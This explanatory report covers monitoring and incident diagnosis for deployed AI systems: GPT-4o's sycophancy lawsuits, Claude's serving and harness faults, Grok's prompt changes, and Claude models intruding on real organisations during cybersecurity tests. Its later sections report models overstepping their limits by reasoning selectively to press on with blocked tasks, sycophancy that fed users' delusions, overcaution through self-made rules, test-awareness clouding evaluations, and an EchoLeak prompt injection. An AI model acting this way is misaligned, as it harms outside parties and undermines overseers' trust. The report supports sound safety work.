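Seven lawsuits filed in California in November 2025 claim that ChatGPT drove people to suicide and harmful delusions. According to Fortune (2025), the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. One plaintiff, a man with no history of mental illness, says that the harm "was not a glitch or an unforeseen edge case" in a complaint published by the Tech Justice Law Project (2025), which represents some of the plaintiffs. The psychiatrists Frances and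 Pierre (2026) report at least ten known suits against OpenAI and another chatbot maker, Character Technologies, by the end of 2025. The Tech Justice Law Project says that a California court began grouping the OpenAI cases into one proceeding in February 2026.

If the plaintiffs are right, OpenAI recognised the hazard and released the model anyway. The post-mortems partly support this. They show that staff had discussed sycophancy before the April 2025 update, but not that anyone had warned of it before GPT-4o's original release in May 2024.

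Whether the chatbot caused the harm is a separate question. A March 2026 review in *The Lancet Psychiatry* found that chatbots may amplify delusions, especially in people already vulnerable to psychosis. Researchers have not established that chatbots cause psychosis in people without that vulnerability, according to eWEEK's *OpenAI Sued Over Claims ChatGPT Fueled Stalking Delusions* (2026), which relies on a Guardian report.

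OpenAI's prevalence figures cannot show whether ChatGPT contributes to psychosis, because some users would show signs of it even if ChatGPT had no effect on them. An A/B test could help because it assigns users to versions at random. But to have an 80% chance of detecting a version that raised the rate by a fifth, from 0.07% to 0.084%, OpenAI would need about 600,000 users in each group. It has enough users for such a test, but its usual A/B tests include only a small number of them.

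### Why the failure was hard to recognise

A classifier, here a program that sorts conversations into categories, counts only the categories someone has defined. A chart of safety problems would have shown no emotional reliance until OpenAI defined and measured it, just as many AI medical devices have no adverse-event reports.

Complaints are a poor way to detect a fault that pleases users. The users a sycophantic model harms most may be among its happiest. Mashable reported that when OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, fans protested that newer models were less warm, and some believed they were in a romantic relationship with GPT-4o. Growing reliance on a model would also look like success on a chart of daily use.

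Averages also hide harm to small groups. Suppose 100,000 people take part in an A/B test and 70 of them show signs of psychosis or mania. If all 70 switched from approving of the model to disapproving, its approval rating would fall by only 0.07 percentage points.

Some of the harm happens to people who never use the chatbot. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that her former boyfriend had used GPT-4o to write false clinical-style reports about her and sent them to her family, colleagues and clients, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026). eWEEK reported that she also says OpenAI ignored several warnings about him. A request for such a report can look like ordinary writing help, and nothing in the conversation shows who later receives it.

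Danger can also build up over several conversations, each of which looks harmless. OpenAI partly addresses this with short, temporary notes about earlier warning signs, which a separate model writes and ChatGPT consults in serious cases. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses in difficult tests spanning several conversations improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. It does not give the starting rates, so the model may still fail often. The notes also cover only those dangers, not emotional reliance.

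### Looking for problems without names

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held three workshops on monitoring in 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) combines the participants' comments with a review of 87 papers. Participants said that it is often unclear what to monitor, and that pop-up surveys mostly get answers from unhappy people. They also mentioned the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data is easiest to get. The report does not measure how common these difficulties are, but the GPT-4o case fits all three. OpenAI had plenty of data on users' clicks but few measurements of what happened afterwards.

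Analysts can look for problems nobody has named yet by having software group similar conversations without a fixed list of categories, then examining the groups. Anthropic's tool Clio looks for patterns in use this way. Its developers caution that it cannot show what users intend or the full effects on society, as Rao and colleagues note, and that more detailed groups reveal more about individuals. Grouping ChatGPT conversations by topic might have revealed the growth in personal advice, but it would not have shown that the answers were too agreeable. Analysts would have to group the answers themselves and compare one version of the model with the next to find that.

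The evidence is better for asking people to look for problems without a checklist. OpenAI's expert testers ran the only check that raised any doubt about the April update. But reviewers need access to relevant data. Rao and colleagues describe an exercise in which teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on seeing samples of the training data, and the team without them failed.

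Open-ended reading works much better for common faults than for rare ones. If 1 answer in 10 is sycophantic, a reader who looks at 30 random answers has about a 96% chance of seeing at least one. Comparing them with the old version's answers to the same questions helps. Possible signs of psychosis or mania appear in about 1 message in 10,000. By the rule of three, a reader would need to read about 30,000 messages for a 95% chance of seeing one.

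People outside OpenAI reported the April problem within days. Outside reports draw on far more use than any pre-release review and can describe harm that never appears in a conversation. For example, the OECD's incident monitor includes the case of a Georgia student who alleges that GPT-4o convinced him he was a prophet (OECD, *Student Sues OpenAI After ChatGPT Allegedly Triggers Psychosis*, 2026). But according to Rao and colleagues, such databases depend on news coverage and differ in their criteria. They can show that a hazard exists but are a poor way to estimate how often it occurs.

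A hazard log could also include observations that are not yet explained. "Testers say the tone is off" is too vague to be a hazard, but it could be logged with an owner and a deadline before launch. The people deciding on the April update would then have had to explain the testers' unease or accept it in writing.

### What developers' policies require

Frontier safety frameworks explain how AI companies will manage catastrophic risks. Most of the twelve companies graded in December 2025 had almost no way to add newly discovered risks to their risk models. Meta's process scored highest, but it starts only when a model can carry out a threat scenario from beginning to end. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that this could miss models that are less capable but still harmful. Nine of the twelve companies scored 0% on looking for unknown risks before release, and none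 scored above 10%.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind used to promise more in their frameworks. An early version of OpenAI's framework included a dedicated team effort to find and add new categories of risk, but the current version does not. Google DeepMind once wrote that its safety case "will be updated" through testing and revised threat models. It now writes that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". These changes in wording do not prove that either company does less in practice. The grading does not cover the new policy Anthropic published in February 2026.

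OpenAI's response to GPT-4o shows that a company can learn from deployment even when its safety framework doesn't require it. Under that framework, OpenAI tracks risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. It counts harm as severe only if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. Emotional reliance develops slowly and would probably not qualify, so the new mental-health tests were mostly a voluntary improvement that OpenAI could drop without breaking its framework.

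An external review of a Google DeepMind safety case asks for firmer arrangements. DeepMind argues that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model cannot cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend, because it lacks the necessary stealth and awareness of its own situation. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, point out that DeepMind describes three threats in prose but provides no hazard log with causes, consequences and severity ratings. They ask for:

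- a hazard log, with an argument that it is complete;
- triggers for re-evaluation, such as a model update, a jump in capability or a change in the scope of deployment;
- a process that feeds odd behaviour and near misses into the log and the estimate of remaining risk;
- measurable limits on when the safety case applies.

DeepMind's case covers "immediate successors" within four months, without measurable criteria. This limit is weak because developers are trying to improve some of the abilities the model supposedly lacks. Barrett and colleagues also question whether severe harm requires stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers without any attempt at concealment. A hazard log that included such accidents would have provided early evidence against the argument.

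The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to approve a release or written it as research. If it was research, the missing log is a much smaller failing. They also had little contact with DeepMind, which may have documents it did not publish. The review is not fully independent of the framework grading, since Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI worked on both.

Their requests are reasonable for any safety case that supports a release, but GPT-4o suggests another trigger for reopening a hazard analysis. Users turned ChatGPT into a source of deeply personal advice without a decision by OpenAI, a model update, or any formal change in the scope of deployment. A developer therefore needs to measure what people use a model for, and reopen the analysis when that changes.

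## Claude's quality faults and the search for the layer at fault

GPT-4o's sycophancy appeared with a new version of the model, so OpenAI knew where to look for the cause. Anthropic had no such clue when users complained in August 2025, and again in March 2026, that its Claude models had become worse. It eventually found three causes for each episode, none of which was a change to a model's weights.

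### Three serving faults in 2025

Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip and sells access directly and through Amazon's and Google's clouds. Its report *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping faults in this infrastructure. Sonnet, Opus and Haiku are Claude models of different sizes.

| Fault | What happened | Began | Requests affected | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
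| Misrouting | Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | 5 August | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour on 31 August | From 4 September |
| Corrupted output | A misconfiguration sometimes produced out-of-place text, such as Thai characters in an English answer | 25 August | Opus 4 and 4.1 for four days, Sonnet 4 for nine; no share published | 2 September |
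| Compiler error | The software sometimes lost the likeliest next word | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4; no share published | 4 to 12 September |

The misrouting became much worse on 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic sent more short requests to the wrong servers. Complaints jumped that day, but engineers did not immediately connect them with the change. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had a very bad session while others noticed nothing.

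Anthropic's tests missed these faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, which leaves its score on the whole task unchanged. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. The corrupted output was the easiest fault to isolate, since stray Thai characters point to the step that picks words. For the compiler error, engineers wrote a small program that gave wrong results on Google's chips but correct ones on ordinary processors. The post gives less detail on how they found the misrouting, but it credits users' specific examples and new tests that better distinguish working servers from broken ones.

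### Three product changes in 2026

The next set of faults was in the software around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives dates for each change, but not the share of traffic it affected.

| Change | In force | Purpose | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort (how long the model thinks) | 4 March to 7 April | Shorter waits | Users found Claude less intelligent |
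| Clearing old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | Cheaper, faster return after an hour's break | A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so Claude became forgetful and repetitive |
| Length limits in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Shorter answers | One test score fell by 3% |

Only the first two changes overlapped. The length limits came six days after Anthropic fixed the caching bug, though users probably experienced one long decline. Anyone who complained on 17 April that the caching fix had failed would have noticed a real quality problem, but the fix had worked.

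Better tests would not have prevented the change in reasoning effort, because Anthropic had already measured a slight loss of intelligence. It told users about the new default but misjudged what they would accept. The caching bug got past human and automated reviewers, several kinds of test and Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only after a session had been idle for over an hour. Two unrelated experiments also hid it, one of them running only inside the company, so staff who tried to reproduce the complaints were often using a version that worked better than the customers'. Anthropic took more than a week to confirm the cause.

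The length limits passed several weeks of testing. Engineers found the problem when they removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. A drop in score from 70% to 67% is easy to miss. A developer needs about 3,800 independent tasks under each prompt for an 80% chance of detecting it, or fewer if both prompts are tested on the same tasks.

Each episode led to new requirements:

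- After 2025, Anthropic said it would run more sensitive quality tests continuously on the live servers, check new releases for unexpected characters, and build tools for investigating complaints without sacrificing privacy.
- After 2026, it said more staff would use the public version of Claude Code, and every change to its system prompt would go through broad tests on each model. Changes that might reduce intelligence would also get a longer trial and a gradual rollout.

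The 2025 requirements dealt with the servers, and in 2026 Anthropic could rule the servers out immediately. But the requirements did little about the harness or the prompt. A hazard log entry for "users get worse answers than the tested model gives" would have covered every layer, and might have led someone in 2025 to ask what else could cause that hazard.

### Why a mixed signal hides a fault

Suppose reviewers would judge 5% of responses bad on a normal day, and 50% of those that a fault affects. If the fault affects 0.8% of requests, the overall share of bad responses is:

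0.992 × 5% + 0.008 × 50% = 5.36%

To compare this with the normal rate, an analyst rates one group of responses from before the fault and another from after it. With a two-sided 5% test and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number needed in each group is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

With p₁ at 0.05 and p₂ at 0.0536, n is about 59,000. When the fault affects 16% of requests, the overall rate rises to 12.2% and about 240 responses per group are enough. On these assumptions, detecting Anthropic's misrouting would have taken almost 250 times as many responses when it began as in its worst hour.

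An analyst who can split the data doesn't have to wait for the fault to grow. For example, all the affected requests might come through a platform with 40% of the traffic and go to a model version that handles a quarter of that platform's requests.

| Responses compared | Share affected | Bad responses | Needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 0.8% | 5.36% | 59,000 |
| The faulty platform | 2% | 5.9% | 10,000 |
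| The affected version on that platform | 8% | 8.6% | 770 |
| The wrong route only | 100% | 50% | 15 |

This works only if the logs record the platform, version and route of each response. The analyst also has to search for the combination at fault, and checking many combinations makes false alarms more likely, just as checking many hazards does. Three platforms, five versions and two routes give 30 combinations. A stricter threshold that allows for 30 comparisons roughly doubles the sample needed, which adds little work when the sample is 15. The responses should also come from different conversations, because messages in one conversation tend to share a server.

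### What error codes and diagnostic tools miss

Outright failures are much easier to find than quality faults, because servers count failed requests automatically and nobody has to judge the quality of an answer. On 16 June 2026, about 10% of requests to Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus models returned errors. According to Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026), the company was investigating within six minutes, narrowed the remaining errors mainly to one model, and ended them in about two hours.

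The best public data on incidents in AI serving consist of failures like this. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) classified 156 serious incidents at Microsoft from April to June 2025. About 60% came from the inference engine, the software that runs the model, 20% from infrastructure, 16% from model configuration and 4% from operations. Automatic monitoring caught 74% before customers reported them. Only about five incidents involved invalid output. However, all 156 came with an error code, which a fluent answer that is merely worse than usual doesn't produce, so the low count doesn't show that bad answers are rare.

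When an incident had several causes, Ranganathan and colleagues chose the one that appeared first in its written summary. Repeat labels agreed about 90% of the time, so the rule is consistent, but it favors whichever cause the summary's writer happened to mention first. The rule would also have reduced each of Claude's episodes to a single cause.

Automated diagnosis has trouble even with one fault at a time. *Beyond Microservices* (Scheinert, Becker and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 methods, including random guessing, on a small system that served a language model. The researchers injected 120 faults into three worker programs and had each method rank six components as possible causes. One method ranked the faulty worker first for every processor overload. But when the researchers halved a graphics chip's power limit, the best method was right only 37% of the time, compared with 33% for always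 naming the same worker. Halving the limit slowed the model but did not change the chip's standard usage figures.

Scheinert and colleagues also examined the mistakes of six methods. Five regularly pointed to the gateway, where requests enter and delays become visible, instead of the faulty worker. The researchers gave each method the time the fault began, which made the experiment easier than most real investigations. Anthropic's misrouting, for example, had begun 24 days before complaints jumped.

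### Tests that separate the layers

An investigator can narrow the search by changing one thing at a time, starting with requests that are known to have gone badly.

| Step | Keep the same | Change | What a difference suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt, harness and settings | Model version | The weights, or something else released with that version |
| 2 | Version, harness and settings | System prompt, then single lines | The prompt |
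| 3 | Everything | Nothing; replay many times | If results vary, chance or a fault that comes and goes |
| 4 | Version, prompt and settings | Bypass the harness and call the model directly | The harness |
| 5 | The complete input | Platform, route or type of chip | The serving infrastructure |

Steps 1, 2, 4 and 5 also need repeated runs. If a fault raises the share of bad answers from 5% to 50%, about 15 runs under each condition will usually reveal it. But if only 0.8% of requests reach a wrong server, those runs will probably all miss it, so the investigator has to choose the route deliberately.

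Bypassing the harness can also mislead investigators. During the caching bug, the harness sent the model a history with most of its earlier reasoning missing. An investigator who copied that input and sent it directly to the model would have seen the same forgetfulness and might have blamed the weights. Sending the full history as well would have shown that the harness was at fault.

To test a line of the system prompt, it is better to remove it from the complete prompt than to add it to an empty one. Anthropic said the length limits hurt quality in combination with other prompt changes, so a line tested alone might look harmless.

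Customers can run some, but not all, of these tests. In 2025, the corrupted output and the compiler error affected only Anthropic's own service, and misrouting on Amazon's platform peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests. A customer with access to both services could have sent the same few hundred prompts to each and found a difference when the problems were at their worst.

### The records an investigator needs

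Testing depends on knowing what the system received and did. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the causes of agent incidents into three groups. System factors are built in before use: training data and feedback, learning methods, the system prompt and the scaffolding (the paper's term for the harness). Contextual factors are the task, the tools and the information the agent encounters. Cognitive errors are visible failures to observe, understand, decide or act correctly. Calling them cognitive does not imply that the agent has a human-like mind.

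One incident can involve all three. In the caching bug, the cognitive error was that Claude repeated work it had already done. The contextual factor was a session left idle for over an hour, and the system factor was the harness code that kept deleting the reasoning. "Claude forgot" describes the event fairly but doesn't identify anything an engineer could fix.

| Records | Examples | What they would show in the caching bug |
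|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Prompts, outside information, reasoning, answers, and the inputs and outputs of each harness component | Reasoning disappears from the model's input after the idle hour |
| System documentation and access | Exact version, settings, change logs, a way to rerun the system | The change of 26 March, and whether undoing it helps |
| Tool records | Tool versions, permissions, state before and after use, errors | Whether a broken tool could explain the agent's odd choices of tool |

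Ezell and colleagues apply their framework to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers discovered in 2025. Hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant reveal private data. Public accounts identify the email as a contextual factor and weak filtering as a system factor. These accounts don't show whether the model treated the hidden commands as the user's request, or distinguished the two and complied anyway. These two errors might need different fixes. The model's written reasoning could help distinguish them, although such reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its answer.

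The framework's main gap is that none of its four types of system factor covers serving infrastructure, so Anthropic's three faults of 2025 have no obvious place in it. Ezell and colleagues say their list is incomplete and that investigators should add to it. They also recommend a change log for each new model version. That log should cover server changes as well, since the misrouting began and then worsened without any new version. (All this assumes that the logs still exist when someone asks for them, which depends on retention rules.)

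### Grok's prompts

Faults in a prompt can be much easier to trace. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI found that someone had changed Grok's prompt without permission on 14 May, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic, according to IT-Online. The change bypassed the company's review process. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI promised to publish its prompts, tighten reviews and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources.

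It was still unclear how much of Grok's behavior the fault explained. Grok had also questioned the death toll of the Holocaust, and The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had not said whether the same change was responsible.

In July, Grok posted antisemitic messages. Musk first said that it had been "too compliant to user prompts", which sounds like a fault in the model. xAI later traced the posts to a code update on 7 July that restored old instructions for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* reports that these instructions included matching the tone of users' posts, so Musk had described the behaviour fairly well but not identified its source. The new controls from May dealt with people editing the prompt and would not necessarily catch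 a code change that altered the instructions Grok received.

Days later, xAI fixed a problem in a different layer from the one that caused it. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web and found a viral meme about Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI said it had adjusted the prompt in response (quoted in Willison, 2025). That change may work for questions about surnames, but another question could lead to the same search results. A hazard log should therefore record the layer of the cause and the layer of the fix separately.

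### Deliberate changes

A developer may make a model worse on purpose. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard that limited its help with building frontier language models. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) drew attention to the passage in the model's documentation that disclosed the safeguard. Users would get no notice when it was active. It could alter their prompts, the model's internal activity or a small set of added weights, so someone outside the company could easily have mistaken it for a fault in any of several layers. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and told Fortune (2026) that it would make the safeguard visible.

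In November, several users accused Claude of sabotaging their machine-learning work. They had some reason for suspicion because, less than two months earlier, Anthropic had written in its post about Claude Code, "We never intentionally degrade our models". *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) reports Anthropic's reply that it had limited some AI research skills while training Fable 5.2, but did not degrade answers about AI research when serving the model. The company thought some complaints reflected "overcaution", in which Claude becomes too attached to rules it has made for itself during a long task.

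Users can partly test these explanations. A limit that comes from training should persist in every harness, while overcaution should fade when the user deletes the self-made rules and runs the task again. But in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*, Breunig (2026) reports having seen no full records or repeatable experiments from the people complaining. In Breunig's own experiments, an offhand remark could lead Claude to change several variables at once without saying so. Other companies' models did similar things, and written instructions to change one variable at a time largely solved the problem. These results make deliberate sabotage less likely in such cases, though they cannot settle the other complaints.

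Some users cited Claude's admission of a mistake. Breunig points out that a model will almost always apologise when challenged, even if its choice was good. Asking the model about its choice can still be useful, because the answer may point to a forgotten instruction that the investigator can remove to test its effect. The log should record the apology as something the model wrote and list the cause as undetermined.

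### Wrong attributions in the hazard log

The compiler error of 2025 arose from an incomplete diagnosis. In December 2024 Anthropic's engineers noticed that Claude's software on Google's chips occasionally dropped the most probable next word, at a setting where it should always choose that word, and they added a workaround. In August 2025 they traced the problem to numerical precision. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit, so different steps could rank different words first. The engineers corrected this and removed the workaround, which now looked unnecessary.

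But the workaround had also been hiding an error in a shortcut for finding the most likely words. The shortcut returned completely wrong results for certain model configurations and numbers of simultaneous requests. In hazard log terms, the engineers removed a control because they had fixed one cause, while another cause of the same hazard remained. Before removing a control, a developer should switch it off and test for the hazard itself across the full range of operating conditions. That would have been difficult here because the error came and went depending on whether debugging tools were running.

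Chance can also make a wrong diagnosis look correct. If the maker of the allergy device had blamed its model for the six omissions and retrained it, a quarter that happened to have few omissions could have persuaded the maker to close the entry while the harness was still cutting long records short.

Blaming the wrong layer also distorts later estimates. If the log counts server faults as errors by the current model, that model's record looks worse than it should. When engineers repair the servers, the next version seems safer even if its weights are no better, and the maker may relax a control as a result.

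Each suspected cause should therefore have its own status. Anthropic confirmed that the compiler error affected Haiku 3.5. For Opus 3 it had only user reports that fitted the error, and on Sonnet 4 it could not reproduce the error. It still reversed the change on all three models. A log could mark these cases as "confirmed", "consistent with reports" and "not reproduced", and list the evidence that would change each label. Such labels matter even more when the suspected cause is the model's own disposition, as it was when Anthropic had to revise its account of Claude's intrusions during testing.

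## Claude's intrusions during testing and the revised account of their cause

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and reached another company's systems. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar events, and it found three within a day. It first blamed them mainly on a faulty test environment, but decided in September that its models' dispositions were also at fault. Engineers can confirm a fault in a prompt or a server by undoing a change, but to test a disposition, Anthropic had to replay the incidents and alter the evidence the models saw.

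### Searching old records

The incidents happened during exercises in which a model tries to retrieve hidden data from a simulated network. The prompts described the models as having no internet access. But according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the exercises, had left access open. In each incident, a model trying to finish its exercise got into an outside organisation's systems without permission.

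Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude might have had internet access. The three incidents involved six runs and three organisations. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions, so waiting for complaints would not have uncovered them.

This search missed a set of transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did. Anthropic came across them in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including records from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity:

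1. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. It flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%.
2. Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts.

The search found the four known incidents again, and no others of similar or greater severity.

### What an incomplete search can establish

A search's recall is the share of real incidents it finds. In a two-stage search, the overall recall is the product of the two stages' recalls. If the first scan catches 95% of incidents and the review catches 80% of those, the search finds 0.95 × 0.80, or 76%, of them. Improving the review cannot recover incidents that the first scan missed.

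Finding four known incidents again is a weak test of recall. A search that finds only 47% of incidents would still find all four 5% of the time. Even 47% is too high as a lower limit on recall, because all four incidents came from one firm's exercises and Anthropic knew about them when it designed the search.

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from the overlap between two catches, and the same method can estimate the total number of incidents here. The first search found three incidents and the wider one found four, including those three, which gives an estimate of 3 × 4 / 3 = 4. The method assumes that the two searches are independent, but both relied on AI to judge transcripts, so both could miss an incident that looks harmless to Claude.

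The developer could learn more by planting invented incidents of many kinds among the transcripts and counting how many the search finds. If it found all of 29, the developer could say with 95% confidence that recall was above 90% for incidents of those kinds. Reading unflagged transcripts at random would help much less. If staff read 30,000 and found nothing, then by the rule of three there could still be up to about 47,000 incidents among the 472 million transcripts that the first scan set aside.

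Anthropic can therefore say that at least four such incidents occurred, but there may have been more. The searches also don't give a useful rate. Dividing the seven runs involved by all 481 million transcripts produces a tiny number, but about 98% of those transcripts contained no sign of internet access.

### From operational failure to misalignment

In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It had told the models that they had no internet access, and in their written reasoning they often described real systems as simulated. The newest of the three models, an internal research model, had stopped when it recognised a real company, which made Anthropic cautiously optimistic.

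In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. It now identified two faults in the models. One was biased reasoning, a tendency to interpret evidence selectively to justify carrying on. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

The new account fits some of the incidents better than others. Claude Mythos 5 kept describing the internet as simulated despite strong evidence that it was real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon its task, but the command for doing so did not work. The test environment contributed more to this incident than to the others, although the model still did not question whether it had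 permission.

### Replays with altered evidence

Researchers replay an incident by cutting the transcript at a chosen point, changing something the model has seen, and letting the model continue from there many times. A second model counts how often the first takes the harmful action. If a sincere belief that nothing was real had caused the action, evidence against that belief should have made the action less frequent.

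| Model | Change to the transcript | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, about to commit to its plan | Signs that the internet was real | Wrote that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from 11%, but went ahead about 45% of the time either way |
| Mythos 5 | A flat statement that the target was on the public internet | Never went ahead by the original route; looked for a simulated alternative in 22% |
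| Mythos 5 | A reminder of the task's limits | Stopped in 90% if the reminder came last, 40% if it came three turns earlier, 0% without one |
| Internal research model, where it had originally stopped | None | Stopped within ten actions in 5.5% |
| Internal research model | A sentence in its reasoning saying that the target was real | Stopped in 100% |
| Opus 4.7 | Signs that the target was a long-established business | Acted against it in 67%, compared with 69% without the change |
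| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the target's system forbidding access | Acted against it in 23%, mostly just reading |

The first row is the strongest evidence against the July account. The signs changed what Mythos 5 wrote about the target but not what it did. A flat statement did stop it, so it was not wholly indifferent, but it seems to have needed near certainty of harm to stop.

Another of Anthropic's comparisons is weaker evidence of bias than it looks. Separate copies of Mythos 5 viewed each piece of evidence in isolation and judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly reached that conclusion in its reasoning only 1% of the time. But the copies did not see the earlier context, including the assurance that there was no internet access. Anyone who trusted that assurance would reasonably discount some of the evidence. Anthropic also asked the copies directly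 whether the evidence came from real systems, whereas the original reasoning did not address that question in 27% of cases. Bias probably explains much of a gap this large, but a fairer test would give the copies the same assurance.

The replays also give less reason for optimism about the internal research model, because its decision to stop was apparently lucky. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions 43% of the time. If its decisions were closely linked, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth. But in every replay where researchers gave the model a clear way to quit without penalty, it quit within four turns of finding that its assigned target was down.

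Permission affected Opus 4.7's behavior far more than realism did, so a clear notice about permission would be a useful control for that model. Mythos 5 needed reminders so often that training looks like the better remedy for it.

The experiments have several limits. Each replay begins with the model's earlier conduct already in its context, so the model may continue that conduct partly because it has already started. In longer replays, another model simulates the responses of outside systems. Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words, and their output suggested that Mythos 5 had doubts it did not write down. These translations can contain fabricated details, and Anthropic rightly treats them as weak evidence.

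### Newer models and simulated tests

Anthropic next built simulated exercises that no model could solve within the permitted limits. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The latter two rates are much lower than Mythos 5's, but higher than those of the older models Opus 4.7 (22%) and Opus 4.6 (21%). Versions of both older models had caused real incidents, so even a rate in the twenties is little reassurance.

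Anthropic also replayed the original transcripts with the newer models, starting just before the harmful steps. Mythos 5.1 refrained from those steps in roughly 75% to 85% of replays of each transcript. Opus 5 refrained in every replay of Mythos 5's transcript, but in almost no replays of the internal research model's transcript.

In the simulated exercises, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after writing, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Their scores are therefore weak evidence of what they would do if they mistook a real system for a simulation. The testing software is also designed to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raises the rates. A more realistic simulation would help, but no simulation can fully match a real target.

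### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had its own incident that summer. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems on 28 July. Agents under test had acted against real people and organisations without approval. AISI found 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by an OpenAI model, according to eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*. AISI found no resulting harm.

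The July explanation does not fit this case, because AISI had deliberately turned on internet access. The test conditions still contributed. Cyber Daily reports that AISI had mistakenly set tasks with no apparent solution and had not thought it necessary to explicitly forbid such conduct. AISI was also more cautious than Anthropic about what the model believed. In August it said it was not yet sure when the agent understood its actions were real, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

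AISI then searched about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. It also replayed the incident and reported the results in October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attack, although the model often said that attacking would be harmful when asked separately. This is worse than Anthropic's result, in which a flat statement stopped the original plan, but both results may be right because the scenarios differed.

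Newer Claude models attacked less often in AISI's replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Looking only at runs in which the model does not mention a test would not resolve the disagreement, because a model can suspect a test without writing so. Until the two explanations can be separated, a developer should not lower its risk estimate much on the basis of these replays.

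### Two accounts, two log entries

The July and September accounts lead to different entries in a hazard log.

| | July account | September account |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A test environment has an open route to the internet | A model takes harmful action to finish a blocked task |
| Cause | Misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular | Biased reasoning and recklessness; origin in training not established |
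| Requirement | No test may reach an outside system without approval | A model must stop if it cannot finish within its permitted limits |
| Controls | Isolation; software that blocks escapes | Training tasks that reward stopping; new release tests; a working way to quit |
| Verification | Try to connect from inside the environment | Many simulated runs, which the model may recognise as simulated |

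The first entry is much easier to close, because a connection test can clearly show whether the test environment is isolated. Anthropic also acted on it quickly. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, which it published on 31 August, describes software that blocks an attempted escape, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic believes that isolation would have prevented all four incidents. But many deployed agents need the internet to do their jobs, so isolating the test environment doesn't remove the second hazard.

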